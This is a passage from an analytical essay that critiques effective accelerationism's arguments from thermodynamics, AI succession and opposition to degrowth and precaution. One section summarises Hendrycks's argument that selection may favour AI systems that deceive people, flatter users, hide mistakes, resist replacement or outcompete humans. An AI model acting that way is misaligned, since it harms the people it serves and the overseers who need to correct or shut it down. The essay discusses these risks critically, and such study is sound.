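Economies lie in between, and the equation can't be used for them because someone would have to estimate R, the chance that an economy's atoms retrace their paths to last year's positions. Nobody can do this even for a cell without very strong assumptions. The founders are therefore relying on an analogy, and it may mislead them. If two steelworks sell the same steel, the one that burns less coal per tonne can charge less and take the other's customers, so competition rewards saving energy at least as directly as using it. The laws of physics allow total energy use to rise, because people buy more steel when it is cheaper, but they also allow it to fall. Britain's economy has grown by more than a third since 2000 while its energy use has fallen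 by about a quarter, partly because other countries now make more of the goods it buys.

Anything that maintains itself needs a supply of free energy, and a civilization that lets its supply fail will fall apart. Thermodynamics therefore gives a strong reason to worry about running out of energy, but it doesn't imply that a civilization with enough should want as much as possible.

### From what happens to what we should want

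Even if the physics had supported the founders, they would still need to get from what the universe tends to do to what people should do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin describing how they ought to be. He is usually read as saying that an argument with no "ought" in its premises can't have one in its conclusion.

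The founders can answer this objection by adding a premise, and they more or less do when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". The question is then whether anyone should accept that premise. A commenter on the Notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman with cancer on the grounds that her death is the will of the universe and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body will feed younger living things. The LessWrong post points out that nature also tended to kill infants, and people did not feel bound to respect that tendency.

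A defender can answer that the doctor has misunderstood, because the tendency that matters is the spread of life and intelligence, and curing people serves it. But a tumour is also living matter that captures free energy to copy itself, and it grows faster than the healthy tissue around it. Anyone who sides with the patient is therefore choosing between two growing things for a reason other than growth. The obvious reason is that her life is worth something, which a person can believe without any view about thermodynamics.

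In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, argued against contemporaries who treated the struggle for existence as a guide to how people should live. He said that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He thought that societies improve morally by fighting the "cosmic process", and a year later he compared them to a garden, which survives because someone keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over.

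The founders could object that gardeners are part of nature too, which Huxley accepted, but the same is true of regulators. If everything people do is the universe at work, a government that banned advanced AI would be carrying out the will of the universe as much as a company that built it, so appealing to that will gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacked the kind of definition that would make "good" mean whatever captures more free energy. Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics was among his targets. If the definition were right, asking "this future captures more free energy, but is it good?" would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and it plainly isn't. Moore's test is not conclusive, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it is. Chemists settled that question by showing that H₂O explains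 how water behaves. Free energy would have to explain equally well what we already confidently judge to be good or bad, and it does so badly. A large gas flare at an oil field can use more free energy than a hospital, yet we judge the hospital better. The founders can fairly reply that the flare builds and maintains nothing, but then they value what gets built rather than free energy itself.

### The trouble with inevitability

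Land accepted that an unstoppable process needs no campaigners. The founders of effective accelerationism do campaign for growth, because they think people can stop it. If they are right, physics does not determine what will happen, and the case for growth needs another basis. The LessWrong post contrasts this with being thrown out of an aeroplane, when nobody can choose whether to obey gravity.

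Marxists faced a similar objection, that there is no point in organizing a revolution if capitalism is bound to fall. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that an event can be inevitable because of what people will predictably choose to do. An accelerationist could likewise say that growth is inevitable because enough people will always want to be richer and act on it. That removes the contradiction, but each of those people still needs a reason to want growth. Its inevitability is not a reason, since things we would rather delay can also be inevitable.

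The founders could also claim only that growth is likely, not certain. If a civilization has a 70% chance of continuing to grow, campaigning might raise it to 80%. This position is sensible and is probably what most accelerationists believe. But it makes growth an ordinary political cause, and its supporters have to show that growth is good, as supporters of any other cause do.

The claim that growth is inevitable also weakens the founders' idea of catastrophe. If the tendency toward growth holds across the whole universe, other civilizations will presumably capture the energy we leave behind, and our stagnation would hardly matter by the energy measure. Our failure would matter enormously if we were the only civilization, but then there would not be enough civilizations for a statistical law to apply. It is hard to see how the founders can both treat our stagnation as an immense loss and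 trust in a cosmic tendency.

### Siding with what lasts

The founders' best reply is to argue from values people already hold instead of deriving values from physics. Whatever people care about can exist in the future only if something that carries it survives. Groups that won't compete lose out to groups that will, and their values disappear. So anyone who wants their values to have a future should side with what lasts. On this view e/acc only gives practical advice, and it avoids Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is" because the "ought" comes from what people already want. Verdon moved in this direction in 2026, when he made persistence the thing to maximize.

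As advice, this is partly right. A country that lets its neighbours become far stronger may lose the power to protect what it values, and people who want to slow AI down have to take that seriously. But the advice only works if whatever survives still holds those values. If machines with no interest in friendship or music outcompete us, helping them win would preserve nothing we care about. Calling the winner good because it won brings back the premise that the reply was meant to avoid.

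Lasting is also different from growing. Yeast in a barrel of grape juice multiplies until the sugar runs out or the alcohol kills it. England's comparison of RNA and DNA illustrates the same difference at the scale where his physics applies. RNA breaks down far more easily than DNA, so it can copy itself faster for the same amount of heat. He saw this as a possible advantage at the origin of life, but every known cell keeps its genes in DNA.

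## Whether human survival matters in its own right

Someone who favors whatever lasts must still say whether humans need to last too. E/acc's founders have given several answers since 2022, and their critics and defenders quote different ones.

### What the founders have said since 2022

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders wrote that e/acc has no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain cells or silicon chips. Some of the founders, including Verdon, called themselves post-humanists. They thought consciousness would have to move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars, and that working toward this was one of the best ways to help civilization grow. Another of their founding posts made human flourishing a goal.

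The Notes also argue against fearing a successor, on the grounds that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared the one that branched off from it. That gives us a reason to be glad that nothing stopped the branching, but it gave the older species no reason to welcome it. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, after our species had spread into their lands, and a Neanderthal who foresaw this would have been right to worry.

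On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon replied that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones, and that AI with no tie to biology would exist beside them. He conceded that "we may dilute ourselves". He also expected everything to converge on whichever arrangement of matter grows the most, so people could either join in or get left behind.

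The same month, Mowshowitz wrote that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and that Verdon would call the result good. He estimated that only about 15% of the people who use the e/acc label agree. One commenter called such accusations smears, because someone can deny that humans are special without welcoming an AI that murders them. The commenter still thought an accelerationist would be glad that conscious AI survived if an asteroid killed everyone or people stopped having enough children. Many people who would grieve for humanity could share this much milder view.

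In the July 2026 interview on Manifold, Steve Hsu asked what Verdon would say to someone who is attached to the human body and thinks nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said he understood, since evolution built people to want their genes and ideas to last, but he asked such a person to look at the whole contest from outside. He said that all of us consist of the same rare and precious kind of matter, and that morality should not depend on the substrate.

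Verdon then described four paths. People who stay as they are gradually lose fitness and die out. Others change their biology quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI. Others merge with machines, and some machines develop separately, with no human part. Verdon expects all four to happen and says he is at peace with that. His message to people who want to be part of the future is "accelerate or die". The investor Joe Lonsdale had already used that slogan in the title of an interview with him, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

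The slogan is false as a general law. Hsu joked that people who refuse to accelerate can always join the Amish, who reject much of modern technology. The Amish have roughly doubled in number every twenty years, so their genes and ideas are spreading faster than those of almost any group that embraces new technology. But their country's army and courts protect them, and its other citizens mostly leave them alone. A group that slows down can survive if its stronger neighbours tolerate it, and humanity's stronger neighbour might be AI.

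### Four readings of these statements

The founders' statements support at least four views of what humans are for. These views differ most on a future in which humans die out and AI keeps expanding.

| Reading | Passages that support it | If humans die out and AI keeps expanding |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are a means to growth | We should follow the "will of the universe" (2022); whatever grows most will win (2023); captured energy measures progress better than happiness does (2026) | No loss |
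| Humans are the present carriers of intelligence and consciousness | Consciousness should move to new substrates (2022); life is a rare and precious state of matter (2022 to 2026) | A success if the machines are conscious, a catastrophe if they are not |
| Human lives count alongside growth | Human flourishing is a goal (2022); we have a duty to future humans (2023); AI should bring longer and better lives (2026) | A loss, which growth might or might not outweigh |
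| Humans survive by merging with machines | Augmentation is the likeliest future (2023); merging is one of four paths (2026) | Depends on whether any of the survivors still count as human |

If humans are only a means to growth, they are worth keeping only while they are efficient. Verdon admires the brain's efficiency. He said on Manifold that the cleverest people think on 20 watts, while Anthropic's model Mythos needs far more, perhaps a megawatt cluster. He also hopes that his own company's hardware will deliver 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt, which would cut the megawatt to 100 watts. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts per person, counting homes, farms, factories and transport. Verdon was guessing at the megawatt, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who valued people only for their efficiency might soon have to rank them below AI. Verdon does not draw that conclusion. He calls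 the biological substrate "totally underexplored" and wants AI to help people improve their own genes.

The idea that humans are carriers of something more general best fits what the founders explicitly say they value. Verdon ended the 2026 interview by calling more intelligence for civilization "the ultimate good". This view requires impartiality between a human mind and an equally rich machine mind, which many philosophers would accept. But valuing two minds equally does not mean that one can replace the other without loss. Someone who thinks French and Japanese lives matter equally does not think that everyone in France could die without loss as long as enough extra babies were born in Japan.

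Other passages do suggest that the founders value human lives for their own sake. These passages count against a Mother Jones writer's description of e/acc as "outcome neutral", meaning that its followers would accept any future the technology companies produce. But the founders never say how much weight they give human lives relative to growth. If a civilization would grow 1% larger by getting rid of its humans, somebody who gives human lives any real weight of their own would keep the humans. If the gain were a thousandfold, the answer would depend on how much weight that person gives them.

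Merging is mainly a forecast, and it doesn't settle how much of a person or species must remain to count as survival. Verdon thinks of survival as keeping "mutual information" with the future, which is roughly how much the future would reveal about what existed before. He sees a trade-off in which never changing reduces fitness and changing fast loses this information. By this standard the Neanderthals partly survived, because most people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, though few people would call that a good outcome for the Neanderthals.

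Verdon also points out that humans would keep changing even if we shut down every machine, but the change would be slow. At the usual mutation rate, random drift replaces about one letter in 200,000 of the human genome over 10,000 years. Natural selection can alter particular traits much faster, but neither process requires a generation to die early. If AI displaced us within a few decades, people living at the time would suffer from it.

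He would like to upload his mind to a computer one day, though he says nobody knows how finely a machine would have to simulate a brain to capture it. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post believes in "alignment by default" but suspects that the substrate matters a lot, and would refuse to upload without first doing a reversible trial of artificial neurons. The commenter wants evidence of substrate independence, while the founders ask people to work towards it.

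### Would conscious minds outcompete the rest?

If humans matter as carriers of consciousness, whether their extinction would be a catastrophe depends on whether the machines that replace them would be conscious. The founders claim in the Notes that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" ones and that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence reaches a certain scale. These claims fit together badly, because the second implies that there will be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. If such zombies can exist, scale does not guarantee consciousness, and humanity's successors might be zombies.

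Thermodynamics offers no help. None of the terms in England's formulas depends on whether a piece of matter feels anything.

Evolution provides a better argument. The brain uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest, and natural selection tends to remove features that use a lot of energy and do nothing, as it did with the eyes of cave fish. If consciousness uses energy, it probably does something useful. Psychologists have found some support for this in people with blindsight, who have damage to the brain's main visual area and say they see nothing in part of their field of view. When researchers make them guess, many can point to objects there with surprising accuracy. But they rarely use this information unprompted, so awareness may help people act on what their brains detect.

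The same patients are also evidence for the other side, because they point accurately at things they are not aware of. Consciousness might be a by-product, like the redness of blood, which comes from the iron compound that carries oxygen but does not help carry it. If consciousness comes with the particular way brains process information, a machine that does the same work differently may not have it.

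Verdon's own view of intelligence strengthens this objection. He told Fridman that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible kinds. On Manifold he gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does something no human can do in their head. If intelligence takes so many forms, the fact that humans feel things is weak evidence that other intelligences do, and hardly anybody thinks AlphaFold feels anything.

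Even if consciousness gave machines a real advantage, it might come too late. If unconscious machines doubled in number every 12 months, and conscious ones doubled every 11 months but started ten years later, the conscious machines would need 110 years from their start to catch up. By then, if each kind had started with a single one-kilogram machine, each would outweigh 200 billion Earths. In practice, the unconscious machines would have taken all the available matter long before that. A commenter on *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* argued that the first AGI probably won't be conscious, so anyone who wants to preserve consciousness has a reason not to hurry towards it.

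The winners might also be conscious in ways that few people would value. Another commenter, who does think consciousness gives an advantage, doubted that fun or happiness gives much of one. The founders' prediction would hold even if the machines were conscious but felt no joy.

Verdon has no obvious way to test the prediction. On Manifold, he said that when people accuse him of maximizing suffering, he asks them what suffering is, since from a physicist's standpoint it is "not even an objective thing". He prefers captured energy because an observer can measure it. But an observer can't measure consciousness either. If suffering is too subjective to guide ethics, then so is consciousness, and Verdon loses his reason for preferring conscious successors to zombies. To keep that preference, he would have to accept that suffering can matter too.

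### Wolves, dogs and Hendrycks's argument

Conscious machines might still have no use for people. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described this danger in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because companies build many versions, base the next ones on those that did best, and drop the rest.

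Hendrycks then asked which traits would spread. Businesses and armies compete, so if one gains speed by handing decisions to AI, its rivals have to do the same or lose. Systems that gain influence, deceive people or make themselves hard to replace may stay in use longer than others, even if nobody wants this. He concluded that the most successful AI systems will probably be selfish in the biologist's sense, acting in ways that help them spread with little regard for humans. He did not think this was inevitable, and he recommended designing AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

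Verdon replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast by comparing neural networks to dogs, which people bred from wolves. He counted a network as alive while somebody is running it, so people select which networks survive. He praised dogs as "very clear in their expression" and well aligned with us.

This describes most AI products today well. If a chatbot insults customers, they leave, and its maker retrains or withdraws it. But buyers can only select for what they can observe. Dogs have a small muscle, mostly absent in wolves, that raises the inner eyebrow and makes their eyes look larger and more like a baby's. Some researchers think people unknowingly favoured the dogs that had it, so the expressions Verdon praises may have evolved partly because they appeal to us. Customers could likewise favour an AI system that flatters them or hides its mistakes over one that serves them better.

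Domestication can also be reversed. Dingoes, which mostly live wild and sometimes kill sheep, descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago. They did not need to rebel, because once they could feed themselves, their usefulness to people no longer determined which of them survived.

The domestication reply needs people to keep selecting AI systems by switching off those that serve them badly, and Verdon's later remarks make that harder. In 2026 he described today's systems as "stateless", meaning that they start up, read some notes, do some work and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival. But he is also interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines. He could say that withdrawing a faulty product differs from threatening to unplug every machine, which he warns against, but a system that wants to survive may treat both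 as threats.

### When the machines no longer need customers

The reply is weakest if AI systems come to trade mainly with each other. Suppose a change to an AI company's systems would raise its sales to other machines by 1% and halve its sales to people. If people buy half of its output, the change cuts its revenue by about a quarter, and the company will reject it. If people buy only 1%, revenue rises by about half a percent. The change raises revenue once the human share falls below about 2%. This can happen without any machine disliking humans, and no law of economics keeps the human share above that level.

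Verdon told Hsu that capitalism turns greed into a kind of altruism that self-preservation forces on everyone. This is true as long as each side needs the other. Economists would add that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. But the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

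Unlike horses, people can own things. If humans owned most of the shares in AI companies, they could keep spending after their work had lost its value, and the machines would still have human customers. This is the best way to fix Verdon's argument, but the argument would then depend on property rights instead of markets. Those rights depend on courts, police and armies. If AI systems run these too, humans will keep their property only if the systems respect it, which the argument from markets was supposed to guarantee.

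Verdon also replied to Hendrycks that AI alone might not beat humans working with AI. That may be true only for a while, as it was in chess. For a time after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person and a computer playing together could beat a strong computer alone. Now the programs are so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Most work is messier than chess, and people may contribute to it for much longer. But if Verdon is right that whatever grows most will win, partnerships and merged beings will keep their human part only while it helps them grow.

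### Others who welcome a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted succession before e/acc's founders did. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing creatures able to build their own replacements. He welcomed this and called the machines the children of our minds. Parents do accept that their children will outlive them, which makes the metaphor attractive, but they also usually spend years raising them, and children don't normally push their parents out of existence.

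Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards, is blunter. According to Truthdig, he says that AI will inevitably succeed us, acknowledges that it may displace us from existence, and says that "we should not resist". Like Verdon, he moves from a forecast to advice. Even if the forecast is right, people might still want to delay the succession or influence what succeeds them.

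The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium called "Worthy Successor", sets a condition that Verdon and Sutton do not. In a press report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life. On this view, it would be a disaster if an unworthy machine defeated us. Faggella therefore has a reason to go slowly until somebody can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one, whereas the founders leave the choice to competition. However, eight billion people would not agree on who is worthy, and a clever enough machine might fool them.

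Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saw merging with digital intelligence as a way for humans to avoid being replaced. In a 2017 passage quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he guessed that humans would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Verdon treats merging as one of several things that will happen, and he doesn't say that anything has gone wrong if it fails.

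*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and an ideology that makes our replacement sound desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. This may well be part of the explanation. Verdon, by contrast, says that people who fear AI are anxious and cannot bear uncertainty. Both could be right about the psychology without showing that the other side's belief is false.

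### Defending a special concern for humanity

A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes a problem with defending human survival for its own sake. Once you say what makes human lives valuable, you allow that replacing humans might be best. If it is intelligence, a machine could be more intelligent, and if it is happiness or depth of feeling, a machine might eventually have more of those too. The commenter thinks that many versions of succession are obviously bad but that nobody can yet justify ruling out all of them.

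One reply is that we don't value humans only for qualities that something else could have in greater amounts. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Few museums, for example, would destroy a good painting to make room for a better one. On this view, a richer machine civilization would be a good addition to the world, but it would not make up for the loss of the human one. However, a large enough improvement could outweigh the reason to keep what exists, and accelerationists think the improvement would be enormous.

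Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought we could reasonably ask anyone who agreed with them which side they were on. Peter Singer compares favouring one's own species to racism. Williams replied that racists usually rely on false claims about the people they despise, whereas "he's a human being" needs no such claims to be a reason for helping someone. His reply shows that loyalty to humans need not rest on a mistake, but not that it should win when the other side also has minds and interests.

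Verdon thinks people who call e/acc insufficiently human-centred are making a mistake. On Manifold he likened them to people who yelled at Galileo for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. But Galileo's opponents had a fact wrong, and caring especially about humans need not rest on a factual claim. A mother can care more about her own son than about other boys without believing he is the cleverest boy in town, and no discovery about the other boys would refute her. Verdon also attributes our attachment to humans to evolution, which is probably right. Evolution presumably also gave us the sense that life and intelligence are precious, and he doesn't treat that as a bias to overcome.

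Much of the practical disagreement doesn't depend on loyalty to a species. If AI killed the people now alive, or took what they need to live, it would wrong each of them, and someone with no special attachment to *Homo sapiens* can agree. The philosophical dispute is clearest in a case where nobody dies early, the last humans live long and happy lives, and conscious machines carry on after them. Someone who values humans only as carriers of consciousness would see nothing to regret in that, while Cohen's and Williams's arguments both give reasons to regret it.

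## Degrowth, sustainability and precaution described as civilizational suicide

Many accelerationists want growth for a simpler reason than thermodynamics. They think people suffer and die without it, and that environmentalists and cautious regulators are leading civilization to kill itself. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote that societies, "like sharks, grow or die".

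404 Media noticed that Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. He also names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among his "patron saints". But he disagrees with them about what growth is for. He borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" but insists that it "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". If machines flourished and people died out, he would have to call that a failure, so his case depends on whether slower growth kills people. He and his business partner Ben Horowitz seem to stand by that case, since their firm reissued their conversation about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) on 1 January 2026.

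### Grow or die

Andreessen argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. In his view, rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth forever. He says a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum thinking and internal fighting, then "degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". Verdon presented the same choice, to "grow or die", on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that people who decelerate will "move back in the forest" and return to a primitive state, and he called fear "the civilization killer".

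The shark is a poor comparison. The saying that sharks must keep swimming or die is true of only some species, and the Greenland shark grows about a centimetre a year and can live for more than 250 years. Countries can also last a long time without much growth. Japan's economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, while life expectancy has risen by about five years, to 84, and the murder rate is among the lowest in the world. But Japan kept using medicines and machines invented in faster-growing countries, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen if the whole world stopped growing.

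For most of human history, living standards hardly rose, as the writer Marian Tupy points out in Andreessen's opening quotation. People lived short, poor lives, which is a strong reason to want growth, but their societies did not collapse for lack of it. Evidence about sudden falls in income supports Andreessen better. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30%, on average, after financial crises. But the people Andreessen attacks mostly want a plateau or a planned decline, not a crash.

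He makes a stronger charge about AI. He writes that any slowdown "will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was stopped from existing would have prevented them. This sounds absurd if slowing down merely fails to save people, because nearly everyone does that every day. His firm has raised billions of dollars to invest in cryptocurrency rather than buy malaria nets, and nobody calls that murder. A better version compares regulators to someone who holds back a lifeguard, which is much worse than not swimming out oneself. Officials who forbid a dying patient to take a company's working cure bear some responsibility for her death.

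But the lifeguard comparison assumes that the rescue would work and endanger nobody else, and people disagree about whether either is true of AI. By the same standard, a company whose carelessness with AI killed people would also be guilty.

### What the people on his list want

Andreessen describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "Sustainable Development Goals", "Precautionary Principle" and "de-growth". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says "our elites" have a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". It is odd that he lists existential risk, because Bostrom's definition already covers the permanent stagnation that Andreessen fears.

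The phrase "the limits of growth" refers to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows and three colleagues at MIT used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. They concluded that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden fall in population and industry. They hoped the world could avoid that fall by levelling off first, with births equal to deaths and investment only replacing what wore out. In one simulation that levelled off, average income was three times its 1970 level and life expectancy was almost 70 years. They called new technology "both necessary and welcome" in such a world, and wanted more of it in recycling, solar power and medicine.

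Meadows and her colleagues wanted an end to growth in population and industry. Because technology would keep improving, Bostrom might not count their stable world as permanent stagnation, but e/acc's founders would. Growth has turned out better than Meadows and her colleagues expected. World population and income per person have both more than doubled since 1970, and life expectancy has passed 73. Growth has therefore delivered much of what the stable world promised, to far more people. Their model's main forecast runs until 2072, so it hasn't failed yet, but the model left out much of how people respond to shortages. The economist Julian Simon, another of Andreessen's patron saints, argued that people find substitutes for whatever runs short. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and after inflation all five did.

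Degrowth is a programme for a planned, fair reduction of energy and material use in rich countries. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist and one of its main advocates, wants rich countries to make fewer SUVs, weapons and private jets, and to spend more on health care, public transport and renewable energy. He wants poor countries to use more energy. With Dylan Sullivan, he estimated in 2024 that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and materials the world uses today. Giorgos Kallis, an ecological economist who wrote a book subtitled *Why Malthus Was Wrong and Why Environmentalists Should Care*, thinks societies should choose limits because they would live better within them, not because there are too many people.

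The charge of civilizational suicide fits the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (2015) even less well. The goals include economic growth of at least 7% a year in the poorest countries and modern energy for everyone. Hickel has criticized them for this.

| Target | Does it call for fewer people? | For less energy? | For slower technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | No, for a stable number | For an end to industrial growth, which would limit energy use | No |
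| Degrowth | No | Yes, in rich countries | For some products |
| Sustainable Development Goals | No | No, for more energy where people lack it | No |
| Precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration | No | No | Only where serious or irreversible damage threatens |

Andreessen is right that degrowth means using less energy. Cutting world energy use to 30% of its current level would take humanity from 0.73 to 0.68 on the Kardashev scale, roughly its level in the late 1960s. The founders of effective accelerationism would count that drop as a loss in itself, but Andreessen measures success by human lives, so to call it a loss he would have to show that people would suffer.

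He could make a fair case. World output is a little over $20,000 per person a year, adjusted for prices, or about a quarter of the American figure. If the world economy stopped growing today and everyone shared income equally, the average American would lose nearly three-quarters of their income, and it is hard to imagine voters agreeing to that. Governments also rely on growing incomes to pay pensions and debts, so even a planned contraction could feel much like a recession. Hickel answers that income is a poor guide to welfare, and Costa Ricans do outlive Americans on about a third of the income. Their example shows that a country can live well on less, but not that a rich country can reduce its income to that level without a crisis.

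### Managing the climate or innovating a way out

Advocates of degrowth also argue that growing economies aren't cutting emissions fast enough to stabilize the climate. Jefim Vogel and Hickel examined 11 rich countries whose emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. At that rate, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same, but cheaper solar panels, batteries and electric cars could raise it considerably.

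Verdon would rather innovate a way out of the climate crisis than manage it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he listed the greenhouse effect among problems too complex for ordinary computers because it depends on quantum mechanics. He saw quantum AI as a capability that civilization needed and worked on it for several years. He then left, partly because the wait for it was starting to look like the wait for nuclear fusion. His career is therefore a reason not to rely on an invention arriving in time.

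Managing a problem can also lead to inventions. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar power to the grid. Manufacturers responded by building bigger factories, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the decade after 2010. William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, two economists Andreessen cites with approval, want governments to put a price on carbon, which would work through the market he trusts. Andreessen points out, roughly correctly, that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a century ago, but the population has tripled since then, and warming depends on total emissions.

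### What precaution has cost

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' best example. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. American coal plants generated about 1,970 terawatt-hours in 2000, so at that rate they killed some 48,000 people that year. Lucas Henneman and colleagues reached a similar number by tracing soot from individual power plants and matching it to health records. They attributed about 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans to coal between 1999 and 2007.

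Andreessen writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. That many reactors of typical size would have produced twice as much electricity as the country used in 2000, and about 250 could have replaced its coal plants. The United States had 104 that year. If fear of nuclear power kept the rest from being built, that fear has killed far more Americans, through coal pollution, than nuclear accidents have killed people worldwide.

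Fear was only part of the reason. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because interest rates had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. France did build its reactors quickly and got most of its electricity from them, but a state monopoly built them to a government plan, which makes France an awkward example for someone who lists central planning among his enemies.

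Andreessen also claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power. German officials developed it in the early 1970s mainly to deal with air pollution. Germany's atomic law had required precautions against damage since 1959, but parliament passed that law to promote nuclear power. In 1978 the constitutional court upheld the licensing of a new type of reactor at Kalkar and said citizens had to accept the small remaining risk.

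In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures. Andreessen thinks the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. Under the Rio version, a village could have kept cooking with fire while building chimneys and training a fire brigade, even before anyone had proved how fires spread.

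His objection is much stronger against the Wingspread Statement of 1998, in which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners put the burden of proof on whoever introduces a technology, because nobody could have proved that fire was safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions carry risks too. It would forbid a government to build a nuclear plant, because the plant might leak, and also to cancel one, because people would burn coal instead.

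Drug approval involves the same trade-off. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat studied how much evidence the FDA should demand before approving a drug. The agency normally accepts about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, they calculated a best threshold closer to 25%, because the patients have so little to lose. They did not find the same for every disease. Caution has also saved people, most famously when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative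 that damaged the limbs of more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States.

In 2004 Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in response to the precautionary principle. He valued people's freedom to innovate highly, and wanted assessments of a technology to count the opportunities a restriction destroys as fully as the harms it prevents. He put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. This is mostly good advice for drugs and reactors. Coal smoke killed people whether or not regulators counted those deaths when they restricted reactors, and the maker of the painkiller Vioxx could withdraw it when it turned out to cause heart attacks.

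More also wanted irreversible harms to take priority over temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible, so his principle and the Rio version nearly agree on it. They differ on what to do when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Under More's rule, people who fear AI would have to show that the danger is real before anyone restricted it, but some of the evidence might appear only once an AI system was powerful enough to do the damage.

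### Thiel on stagnation

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, agrees that fear has slowed technology, but he does not call the fear groundless. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he dated the slowdown to the 1970s and said that computers and the internet kept improving while most other fields progressed much more slowly. He thinks people became afraid of nuclear weapons after a delay, and that environmentalism then turned against technology when it could have campaigned for carbon-free reactors. He would "somewhat deregulate" the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to get new cures and new kinds of nuclear power.

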